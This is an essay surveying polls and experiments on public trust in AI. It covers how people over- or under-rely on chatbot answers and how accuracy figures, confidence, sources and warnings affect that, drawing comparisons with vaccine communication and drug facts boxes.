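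Regulation is one example. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, though the Democratic majority was much larger. The researchers also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on AI regulation, a very large gap but the smallest for any issue in the survey. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gap was 75 or 76 points.

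The gap between the parties can also widen when a question involves a political conflict. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Department of Defense because Anthropic wanted to keep its tools out of autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. In a YouGov poll that month, Democrats said by a wide margin that AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, while Republicans leaned the other way. The parties mostly agreed when YouGov asked in May whether AI was developing too fast, a question with no such conflict attached. They had also differed only modestly in a 2025 poll by the University of Chicago's energy institute (EPIC), reported in *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*.

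| Poll | Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers University | Late 2024 | Confident that AI will act in the public interest | 56% | 45% |
| EPIC | 2025 | AI will do more to hurt than help the US economy | 38% | 32% |
| Eom and colleagues | October 2025 | AI is mostly or very risky for society | 49% | 47% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
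| YouGov | March 2026 | AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools | 64% | 24% |
| YouGov | May 2026 | AI development is moving too fast | 77% | 68% |
| Rutgers University | July 2026 | Confident that AI will act in the public interest | 44% | 56% |
| Rutgers University | July 2026 | AI should be strictly regulated | 62% | 57% |
| YouGov | September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |

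The best evidence of change comes from Rutgers University, because its researchers asked the same question twice. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, Democrats' confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell by 12 points and Republicans' rose by 11, while overall confidence barely changed. Both groups have access to the same AI systems, so a change in reliability cannot easily explain these opposite shifts. They were most likely responding to politics, since Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys.

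That does not prove motivated reasoning. Whether AI serves the public interest depends partly on who regulates it and what the government does with it. A Democrat who trusted the Biden administration to supervise AI companies but does not trust the Trump administration to has a reason to be less confident, even if chatbots have become more accurate. A Republican may have the opposite reason. A change of president alters people's expectations as well as their loyalties, which is the kind of ambiguity that Tappin, Pennycook and Rand describe. Researchers could ask Democrats and Republicans how many of a particular system's next 100 answers they expect to be right, because a gap on that question would be much harder to justify by who is president.

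If motivated reasoning is strong, a benefit message should raise trust most among people whose party or values already incline them towards AI. Average trust could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how many people are on each side and who delivers the message. Resolution would not improve in either group, because party loyalty doesn't help people tell a good chatbot from a bad one. In the four-system example, supporters might trust every system at 0.65 and critics every system at 0.35, and neither group could pick out the best one.

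Information about particular systems could still help both groups, even if they interpret it with some bias. Suppose a supporter and a critic both start by trusting systems A and D at 0.50, then learn that A is right 95% of the time and D 40% of the time. The supporter moves 80% of the way towards good news and 20% of the way towards bad news, and the critic does the opposite. The supporter ends up trusting A at 0.86 and D at 0.48, while the critic trusts A at 0.59 and D at 0.42. They now disagree about A, but both have learned which system is better. The information would fail to help only if the critic ignored the good news or reacted by trusting A less, and Coppock's experiments suggest that such reactions are rare.

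## Experiments in which the system's accuracy is known

In a laboratory, researchers can choose an AI system's answers and know in advance which are wrong. They show each participant a series of answers and record which the participant accepts. If people accept most of the right answers and few of the wrong ones, their behaviour follows the system's reliability, whatever they say about AI in a questionnaire.

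Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. These terms describe what people do, whereas over-trust and under-trust describe what they expect. The table shows how an imaginary person would do on 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the system gets 60 right. Because each question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

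| | At the start | After a benefit message | After information on which answers to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 42 | 50 | 52 |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 16 | 24 | 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 24 | 16 | 30 |
| All answers accepted | 58 | 74 | 62 |
| Correct decisions | 66 | 66 | 82 |

After the benefit message, the person accepts 74 answers instead of 58, but half of the 16 extra answers are wrong, so the person makes no more correct decisions than before. Resolution gets slightly worse. Before the message, the person accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the message reduces this difference from 30 percentage points to 23. Telling the person which answers to doubt raises acceptance by only four answers but adds 16 correct decisions.

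As in the four-system example, whether the message helps depends on how accurate the system is. At the same rates of acceptance, the message would raise the number of correct decisions out of 100 from 69 to 79 if the system were right 90 times, and lower it from 64 to 57 if the system were right only 40 times.

Some researchers also ask people to answer each question before they see the system's answer, because someone who already agreed with the system is not relying on it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) used this design with 400 Americans, who answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o. The researchers made half of the advice wrong. People got 36% of the questions right on their own and 46% with the advice. They would have scored about 50% if they had always followed the advice, and 62% if they had followed it only when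 it was better than their own answer.

### An introduction that changed how people drove

Of these experiments, Körber, Baseler and Bengler's *Introduction Matters* (2018) comes closest to testing a benefit message. Forty people took a 17-minute simulated motorway drive in a car that steers itself but sometimes needs the driver to take over. Beforehand, half received information meant to promote trust, and half received information meant to lower it. During the drive, they faced two situations in which taking over was optional and one in which they had to take over to avoid a collision. Between these situations, they did a task unrelated to driving.

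*Driver Research*, an article by the driving-simulator maker FAAC, describes the two introductions. Both groups watched a video about automated driving, but the trust-lowering version ended with someone taking over control. In a written overview, the trust-lowered group read that a take-over was possible at any time, while the trust-promoted group read that it was possible but unlikely. Both groups then practised a take-over in the simulator, the trust-promoted group on an empty road and the trust-lowered group at short notice to avoid a broken-down vehicle.

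The introductions had a medium-sized effect on how much people said they trusted the car. The trust-promoted group looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the other task. When they had to take over, they were on average 1.15 seconds slower to act, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 32 metres in that time. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the trust-lowered group. If the introductions had no effect on crashes, all six would fall in one group only about 2% of the time.

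Accounts of the optional take-overs conflict, so the eye movements and crashes are better evidence. The study's abstract reports that the trust-promoted group had higher odds of overruling the car, which is surprising for people who trusted it more. Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research* reports that the trust-lowered group took control 2.5 times as often.

Both groups used the same car, so one group's extra trust was not based on the car's reliability. But the experiment doesn't show that praise alone causes crashes. One group had practised an emergency much like the one it later faced, which could have prevented crashes even if it had no effect on trust. Neither group received a neutral introduction, so it is unclear whether the trust-promoting introduction made people careless or the other one made them careful. The trust-promoting introduction also played down a failure more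 than it praised a benefit. Because Körber and colleagues used only one car, they could not test whether the introduction would have raised trust less in a less reliable car.

A more recent experiment varied what people heard about language models before they used one. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) measured how the messages changed people's reliance on correct and incorrect answers, and reports "nuanced effects". The messages described what kind of thing a language model is, such as a companion, not its successes.

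### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

The most direct alternative to telling people a story about a system's success is to tell them how often it succeeds. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of giving people this information, several years before chatbots became common. They asked 1,994 Americans to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw a computer model's prediction, and could then change their own.

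Some participants read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others were given no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. Halfway through the 40 tasks, each participant saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before they saw this screen, people followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was lower or not given. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction before the screen, and about 1.4% after it. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

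Yin and colleagues ran two more experiments to test how far experience with a model can override claims about its accuracy. In one, 757 people read that a model was 60% or 90% accurate. Which figure they had read still mattered after they saw the model score 100%, but had no detectable effect after they saw it score 55%. In the other, 1,042 people saw the model score 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half. In the second half, it made the same predictions for everyone. People followed it more if it had scored higher in the first half, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. The stated accuracy also had some effect, even when the model had scored poorly.

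A true accuracy figure can therefore raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones. But it does not help anyone find a particular system's errors, because knowing that a model is right 80% of the time does not show which of its answers are wrong.

A model's stated accuracy can be true and still mislead people when conditions change. Yin and colleagues built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 earlier cases. On the cases they selected for the experiment, all four scored 80%.

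Showing a model's confidence in each answer could help people find the doubtful ones. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed people this confidence along with the model's stated and observed accuracy. Confidence affected how accurate people believed the model to be, but stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed its answers.

### What language models know and what users think they know

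Unlike the speed-dating model, which gave only a yes or no, a chatbot answers in fluent prose, often with reasons. The language model also assigns a probability to each possible answer, which users normally don't see but researchers can read as the model's confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this confidence with users' own estimates of whether an answer was right.

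In one study, 301 Americans each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or trivia. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

Steyvers and colleagues used two measures, which correspond roughly to the average gap and resolution. For the first, they sorted estimates into bands and compared each band's average estimate with the share of answers that were right. Suppose someone rates 40 answers at about 90%, of which 60% are right, and 10 answers at about 50%, of which half are right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0, so their average, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.24. The second measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

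People did badly on both measures. They generally overestimated the answers' accuracy, and their resolution was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it did not reach users. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

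The size of the overestimate depends partly on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose them so that the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high, which probably made errors more common than in ordinary use. Participants who expected the usual error rate would have overestimated the models' accuracy on these questions. But that would not explain why participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

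A second set of participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The longest were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest about nine. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right. Their resolution was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this may partly result from training, because developers adjust models towards answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

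Wording also had a strong effect. People gave the highest ratings to answers that began "I am sure", lower ratings to those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the lowest to those that began "I am not sure". These phrases did not depend on the model's actual confidence. When the researchers later kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match that confidence, both the average gap and resolution improved.

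This result is promising but simulated, because nobody used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Better judgment of the model's answers also didn't improve participants' own. On the multiple-choice questions, which they answered after seeing the model's answer, they got no more right when its wording matched its confidence. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up, ask an expert or put off the decision.

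### Explanations, sources and confidence

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison between explanations and links to sources. 308 Americans answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with the help of an AI system that got four of them right. The system's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Because half of its answers were wrong, the last two columns of the table are simple averages.

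| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 72.7% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 51.5% |

When the system gave an answer without an explanation or sources, people accepted it more often if it was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The rise was larger for right answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. A company that chose the design whose users agreed with the system most often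 would pick explanations alone, which led to five fewer correct decisions in every hundred than sources alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a source link, and on average participants clicked one in about a quarter of the tasks that offered them. When the system was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Some participants wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but links that didn't support the answer might have made it look credible too.

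In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting the evidence on the same screen. They gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI system's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents to open. Participants could either use the verdict or do more research. They used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, a much larger difference than in the experiment with links. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim.

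Easy access to evidence may explain this success, but everyone had it, so Warren and colleagues could not compare them with a group that didn't. The claims also differed from the questions in the other experiment, and people who were unsure could ask for more research instead of answering.

Displaying the system's certainty was less helpful. People used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. But Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether the verdict was right, so people were responding to a number that gave them no information about accuracy. Confidence displays can improve resolution only if the system's confidence predicts its errors well.

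Explanations can also help if they contain something a person can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people answered questions with an AI system, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The system's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched. In the 2025 experiment with links, a few explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the system answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that make the share about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% when it was consistent.

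These results suggest the following comparison between kinds of information.

| Information | Effect on trust or acceptance | Effect on resolution |
|---|---|---|
| One overall accuracy figure | Higher if the figure is high | Can separate good systems from bad ones, but not right answers from wrong ones |
| Experience with feedback | Higher if the record is good | Can separate good systems from bad ones, and the record can correct a false claim |
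| Confidence for each answer | Higher for confident answers, lower for doubtful ones | Can separate right answers from wrong ones if the confidence is accurate |
| Explanation | Higher for both right and wrong answers | Little improvement unless people can check what it says |
| Sources or evidence | Higher for right answers, lower for wrong ones | Improves it, more so if people read them |

People do not make use of every kind of information that developers add to a system. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises experiments in which highlighting uncertain words or withholding a direct answer reduced over-reliance. However, these measures often slowed people down and did not reliably lead them to accept the right answers.

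Higher trust may also make people less likely to check. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants who trusted the system more said they used the evidence less, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of -0.29). The researchers measured trust at the end, so it's also possible that people lost trust after reading evidence that contradicted the system.

### Giving up on a system after a mistake

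Some people trust a system too little. Yin and colleagues review earlier studies in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it predicted better than people did. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In a simulated factory with an automated fault detector, system failures also affected users' trust more than successes did.

Abandoning a program because it made a mistake can lead to more mistakes. Suppose a manager makes 30 mistakes in 100 forecasts and a program makes 10. A manager who abandons the program after its first mistake will avoid its other nine, but will make about three times as many of their own.

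Favourable information could correct this kind of under-trust if it compares the program's accuracy with people's. A manager who sees only the program's mistakes may think it unreliable, but seeing both scores would give them a good reason to keep it. Yin and colleagues' feedback screen showed people their own score alongside the model's. In an exploratory analysis, they found signs that people trusted the model more after learning that it had outperformed them.

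An exception occurred when the model had done much worse than its stated accuracy. An exaggerated claim could therefore create under-trust later, because users who expected 95% accuracy and got 80% may stop using a system that is still better than their own judgment. Yin and colleagues did not plan the analysis that found this exception in advance, so it needs a separate test.

Aversion may also fade if people keep using the system. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tested drivers in a simulated car that drove itself under certain conditions. The drivers' trust fell immediately after the automation failed, but fully recovered as the drive went on. People who abandon a forecasting program don't get the chance to see it do well again.

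People can also rely on AI too little because they overestimate themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. An accurate account of their own mistakes may help these people more than further information about AI's benefits.

With chatbots, over-reliance seems to be the more common problem, perhaps because people often don't notice the mistakes. Before the experiment with links, the same researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual questions. The participants agreed with 33 of its 34 correct first answers, but also with 9 of its 13 incorrect ones. The sample is tiny, but participants could ask follow-up questions and request sources, as they would at home. This group showed almost no under-reliance that good news about chatbots could have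 corrected.

### Applying the results outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments lasted 10 to 30 minutes. Someone who uses the same system for a year has time to learn where it fails, or to stop checking because it has seldom failed. Drivers who own cars with driver-assistance systems, for example, have far more experience with them than anyone could gain in a 17-minute simulation.

Participants also had little at stake. Nearly all the experiments on AI advice used paid online workers, and in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* the largest possible bonus was 26 cents. People might be more careful about a medical diagnosis, or more willing to defer because the subject frightened them. Yin and colleagues warn that higher stakes might have had an effect even though their ten-cent bonus did not.

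The questions were narrow and had known answers, whereas many requests to chatbots, such as for advice on a difficult conversation, have no single right answer. The researchers also often made the system wrong half of the time so that they could study its errors. The system's accuracy affects how much scepticism is sensible. Suppose someone answering yes-or-no questions catches 40% of the system's wrong answers but also rejects 10% of its right ones. If the system is right half of the time, they make 65 correct decisions in 100, compared with 50 if they accept everything. If it is right 95% of the time, they make about 87, compared with 95 if they accept everything. As language models improve, the same level of scepticism can therefore go from useful to harmful, at least where all errors are equally serious.

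Finally, the participants were users, whereas much of the argument about public trust concerns citizens. A person deciding whether the local hospital should buy a diagnostic program, or whether the government should regulate one, will probably never see its individual answers, so source links and confidence displays do little to help. The accuracy figures that Yin and colleagues tested are more relevant, but each participant dealt with only one model, and none had to choose between a good system and a bad one after seeing an advertisement for AI.

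## Experiments with warnings and balanced information

In the four-system example, a message that covered only AI's risks did no more than a benefit message to help people tell the systems apart. Real warnings could do better if they helped people recognise when a system is likely to fail.

### Warnings about health chatbots

ChatGPT and Gemini already show a short warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of the screen. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed warnings on 500 American adults. One group of 116 saw only the usual line. The other four groups first went through a set of cards. Each card had the name of a risk, a short explanation, a sample conversation about health and the reason the chatbot's reply was a problem. Some groups' cards covered the general risks of language models, while others covered risks specific to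 health. Two of the four card groups also read about how the models' design leads to these problems. All 500 people then looked at the same five conversations with ChatGPT, on subjects such as diabetes, loneliness and healthy eating, and rated their trust.

The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations (Cohen's d = -0.45). A typical person who saw the cards therefore trusted chatbots less than about two-thirds of the people who saw only the usual line. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (d = -0.26). Explaining why the problems arise may have lowered it slightly further, but that effect was not statistically significant.

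Zhou and colleagues had also hoped that the cards would make people more confident about when to use a chatbot for health information. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference small enough to be chance. In written comments, many participants said that people should be careful and check important information, but few said what they would check or how. (Confidence is an imperfect measure in any case, since a person can be confident about a bad decision.)

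The effects depended on how much people knew about AI, which the researchers measured beforehand with two quiz questions. Without the cards, the people who knew least trusted chatbots most and were the most confident about when to use them. The published coefficients imply that the cards lowered trust by about 0.7 points among people who got neither question right, and by about 0.1 among people who got both right. Confidence fell by nearly 0.6 points among the least knowledgeable and rose by about 0.3 among the most knowledgeable. These analyses were exploratory, and Zhou and colleagues ran at least ten of them, so the result for trust (p = 0.033) could easily be luck, though the result for confidence (p = 0.001) is less likely to be.

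Zhou and colleagues regard the narrower gap in trust as a correction, because the cards brought the least knowledgeable people closer to the most knowledgeable. But knowledgeable people can also misjudge how reliable a chatbot is. Suppose a chatbot gets 85% of some kind of health question right, while a novice expects 80% and an expert expects 60%. A warning that lowered the novice's estimate to 60% would close the gap between them, but it would also increase the novice's underestimate from 5 points to 25. If the chatbot were right only 50% of the time, the same warning would make the novice's estimate more accurate. The experiment provides no way to tell which case applies, because no professional had checked ChatGPT's five answers and nobody measured its error rate.

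The trust score also covers more than accuracy. Its 11 items include one on whether chatbots are honest and another on whether people would give a chatbot their name, address and phone number. Someone who became more careful about privacy after seeing the cards would get a lower trust score even if they still expected the same share of correct answers. Such broad measures are common in the field. Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, reviewed 41 papers and found that definitions of trust varied widely.

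Some evidence suggests that people applied the warnings selectively. Zhou and colleagues asked how comfortable people felt using a chatbot or a traditional search engine for five kinds of task. The cards moved preferences away from chatbots for medical questions and for help with living with a condition (d of about -0.3 for each). They had little or no effect on preferences for lifestyle advice or emotional companionship, and companionship was the only task for which people preferred chatbots to search. This pattern could be sensible if chatbots are less reliable on medical questions than on diet. But Zhou and colleagues also cite cases linking chatbots to suicide, so it is not clear that people were right to worry least about companionship.

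Each card described a failure without giving its frequency, just as Morning Consult's 65 examples described successes without giving failure rates. Zhou and colleagues took their examples from published lists of risks and rewrote some to be about health. One participant objected, "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used." The participant may have been wrong, but nothing on the cards could be used to check the claim.

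### Stories of catastrophe and talk of safety

Warnings about AI as a threat to humanity have even less to do with the error rate of any particular system. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each treatment group saw five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms such as bias, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

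The catastrophe headlines increased belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that the headlines distracted people from the harm AI does now, as critics of such stories often claim. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised belief that AI could cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. This looks like spillover from the belief about catastrophe, but the effect was smaller in the third experiment and not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The experiments measured concern about AI in general, and nobody knows the true probability of a catastrophe, so the results cannot show whether the headlines made people's beliefs more accurate.

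Campaigners can choose warnings for their effect on opinion, just as advertisers can choose good news. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people because they thought warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public. They found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more. Choosing warnings this way doesn't take into account how likely each harm is.

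*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's lesson* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, argues that even reassuring talk about safety makes people afraid. Airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising, and by the 1930s they also avoided pictures of mountains, night flying and maintenance work. Gioino argues that Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the whole AI industry sound dangerous by presenting his company as the safe one. Amodei blames the public's negative views on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised.

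Gioino's argument is an analogy and doesn't rest on any experiment with AI. Hoes and Gilardi's results support only the weaker claim that reading about a catastrophe makes it seem more possible. Even if the analogy holds, it is advice about selling tickets. Airlines can leave safety out of their advertisements without misleading many passengers, because governments inspect aircraft and investigate crashes. When a danger is real and people can't learn about it elsewhere, a company that avoids the subject will make them calmer but their view of the danger less accurate.

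### Being open about drawbacks

Most of the best experiments on balanced information are about vaccines and official statistics. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague, reassuring messages with open ones that disclosed either good or bad features of a vaccine. More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Disclosing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

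Lower acceptance is a reasonable response to learning that a product has drawbacks. In Barber's terms, people expected less of the vaccine but thought better of the officials' honesty. An AI company that published its chatbot's failures might likewise lose some users and gain credibility. A poll question about "trust in AI" could miss both changes if they cancelled out. Petersen and colleagues mainly measured acceptance, trust and conspiracy beliefs, which do not show how well people understood the vaccine's risks.

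Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared persuasive texts with balanced ones. In the first of two British experiments, 1,959 unvaccinated adults read one of two texts about COVID-19 vaccines. The persuasive text came from the National Health Service website and described the vaccines as "safe and effective". The balanced text added trial results, the frequency of common side effects and a statement that nobody knew how long protection would last. Readers' ratings of the texts' trustworthiness did not detectably differ, averaging 5.28 for the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one on a seven-point scale.

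In the second experiment, 1,034 adults read about plans for a nuclear power plant and rated the balanced text more trustworthy than the persuasive one (4.92 against 4.70). In both experiments, the gains in trust came from people who started out neutral or sceptical. Only the 14% with the most favourable views of vaccines found the persuasive vaccine text slightly more trustworthy.

However, people who read the persuasive text about nuclear power were more supportive of building the plant, even though they trusted the text less. An organisation that mainly wants approval therefore has a reason to choose the message people trust less. Kerr and colleagues did not include a group that read neither text, so either text could have caused the difference in support. They asked readers how easy the texts were to understand, but a reader can find a text easy and still misunderstand it.

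Balanced information also has to match the evidence. In 2025 the main American public health agency, the CDC, replaced a statement that vaccines do not cause autism with one saying that a link could not be ruled out, although research fairly clearly shows no link. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old version, the new version or neither. People who read the new one judged vaccines riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated. Similarly, a message that described one success and one failure of an AI system that is right 99% of the time would look balanced but mislead almost everyone.

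### Putting a number on uncertainty

Organisations often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this with short texts about unemployment, tigers in India and global temperature. Some of the 1,122 participants in their first experiment read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. The table shows their average ratings on seven-point scales.

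| | Figure only | Figure and range | Figure and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across four such experiments with 4,249 people, a range slightly lowered trust in the figure (d = -0.15) and had no detectable effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the figure much more (d = -0.55). In another experiment by the same researchers, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the rate seem less certain but did not detectably change trust in it or in the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found similar results with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around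 statistics, on public trust* (2023).

This suggests that a company could publish its AI's error rate with an honest range without much harm to its reputation. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is closer to the vague sentence, though people see it so often that it may no longer have much effect.

In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, but people did not find the figure more uncertain when the range was wider. They noticed that there was uncertainty but not how much, perhaps because they had no other range to compare it with. Readers might therefore react the same way to an AI system that is 90% accurate, give or take one point, as to one that is 90% accurate, give or take ten. If so, reporting the ranges would be honest but would not improve resolution.

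Stating uncertainty can also protect trust later. In a two-stage experiment with 2,165 people, Stedtnitz et al. showed some of them a range around the figures for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness. The range did not reduce belief in the figures at first. When the vaccine then performed worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range lost less confidence in it. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues found a similar effect when a health authority had to revise a finding. These results are consistent with Yin and colleagues' data, which suggest that people may give up on a useful model if it falls well short of its stated accuracy.

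### Drug facts boxes

Prescription drug advertising in the United States resembles much AI advertising. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, examined drug advertisements in popular magazines and found that only 13% gave any figures on how well the drug worked. Advertisers who gave figures usually chose ones that made the benefit look larger. An advertisement for Lipitor, for example, claimed that the drug cut the risk of stroke by nearly half. Over four years, the risk fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, so about 13 in every thousand people who took the drug avoided a stroke.

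Schwartz and Woloshin's alternative is a one-page table of what happens to people with and without the drug. WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* describes their table for Lunesta, a sleeping pill. People who took Lunesta fell asleep in 30 minutes on average, compared with 45 minutes for people who took a sugar pill, and slept 37 minutes longer. Readers will disagree about whether that is worth the side effects.

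One trial of these boxes comes close to the test needed for benefit messages, because it used two products of different quality. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* reports that 231 adults saw advertisements for two kinds of heartburn drug, with either a facts box or the usual small print. Of the people who saw the boxes, 68% said they would choose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of the others. The boxes also improved people's understanding of how well the drugs worked. But the trial did not measure trust, so it doesn't show whether the boxes raised or lowered people's opinion of drugs or their makers.

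Facts boxes can also make a product look worse. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a 2026 review that Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces a box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The box shows that the two main trials together found no meaningful benefit for memory, reasoning or daily functioning, and it lists serious harms such as brain swelling or bleeding.

The evidence for facts boxes is promising but limited, and much of it comes from their inventors, who in 2013 were shareholders in a company they had founded, Informulary. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* notes that the developers of a German guideline found only two small randomised trials and made no clear recommendation. *Risk communication in tables versus text* points out that most studies did not compare a box with the same information in another format, so the facts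 may have helped more than the format did. This limitation matters less here than it would to a designer choosing between a table and a paragraph, because an advertisement for AI usually lacks the facts in any format.

### A facts box for one AI system

The same approach could work for an AI system with a narrow task. The example below is for an imaginary program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. All the figures are invented.

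| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide from a photograph of the eye whether a patient should see a specialist |
| Conditions | Trained clinic staff take the photograph with one model of camera |
| Program's errors | Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, it misses 10 cases and wrongly refers 90 healthy people |
| Errors of the alternative | Trained people looking at the same photographs miss 20 cases and wrongly refer 45 healthy people |
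| Who was tested | 5,000 adults aged 40 to 75 at six city clinics |
| Known failures | Among patients with cataracts, it misses 25 cases in 100 |
| Version and date of test | Version 3, May 2026 |

A clinic can't choose between the program and the trained people on overall accuracy alone. The trained people are more accurate (93.5% against 90%), with 65 errors per 1,000 patients compared with the program's 100. But the program misses ten fewer cases per 1,000 patients, half as many as the people miss. It also makes 45 more unnecessary referrals, so a clinic should prefer it if a missed case is more than 4.5 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

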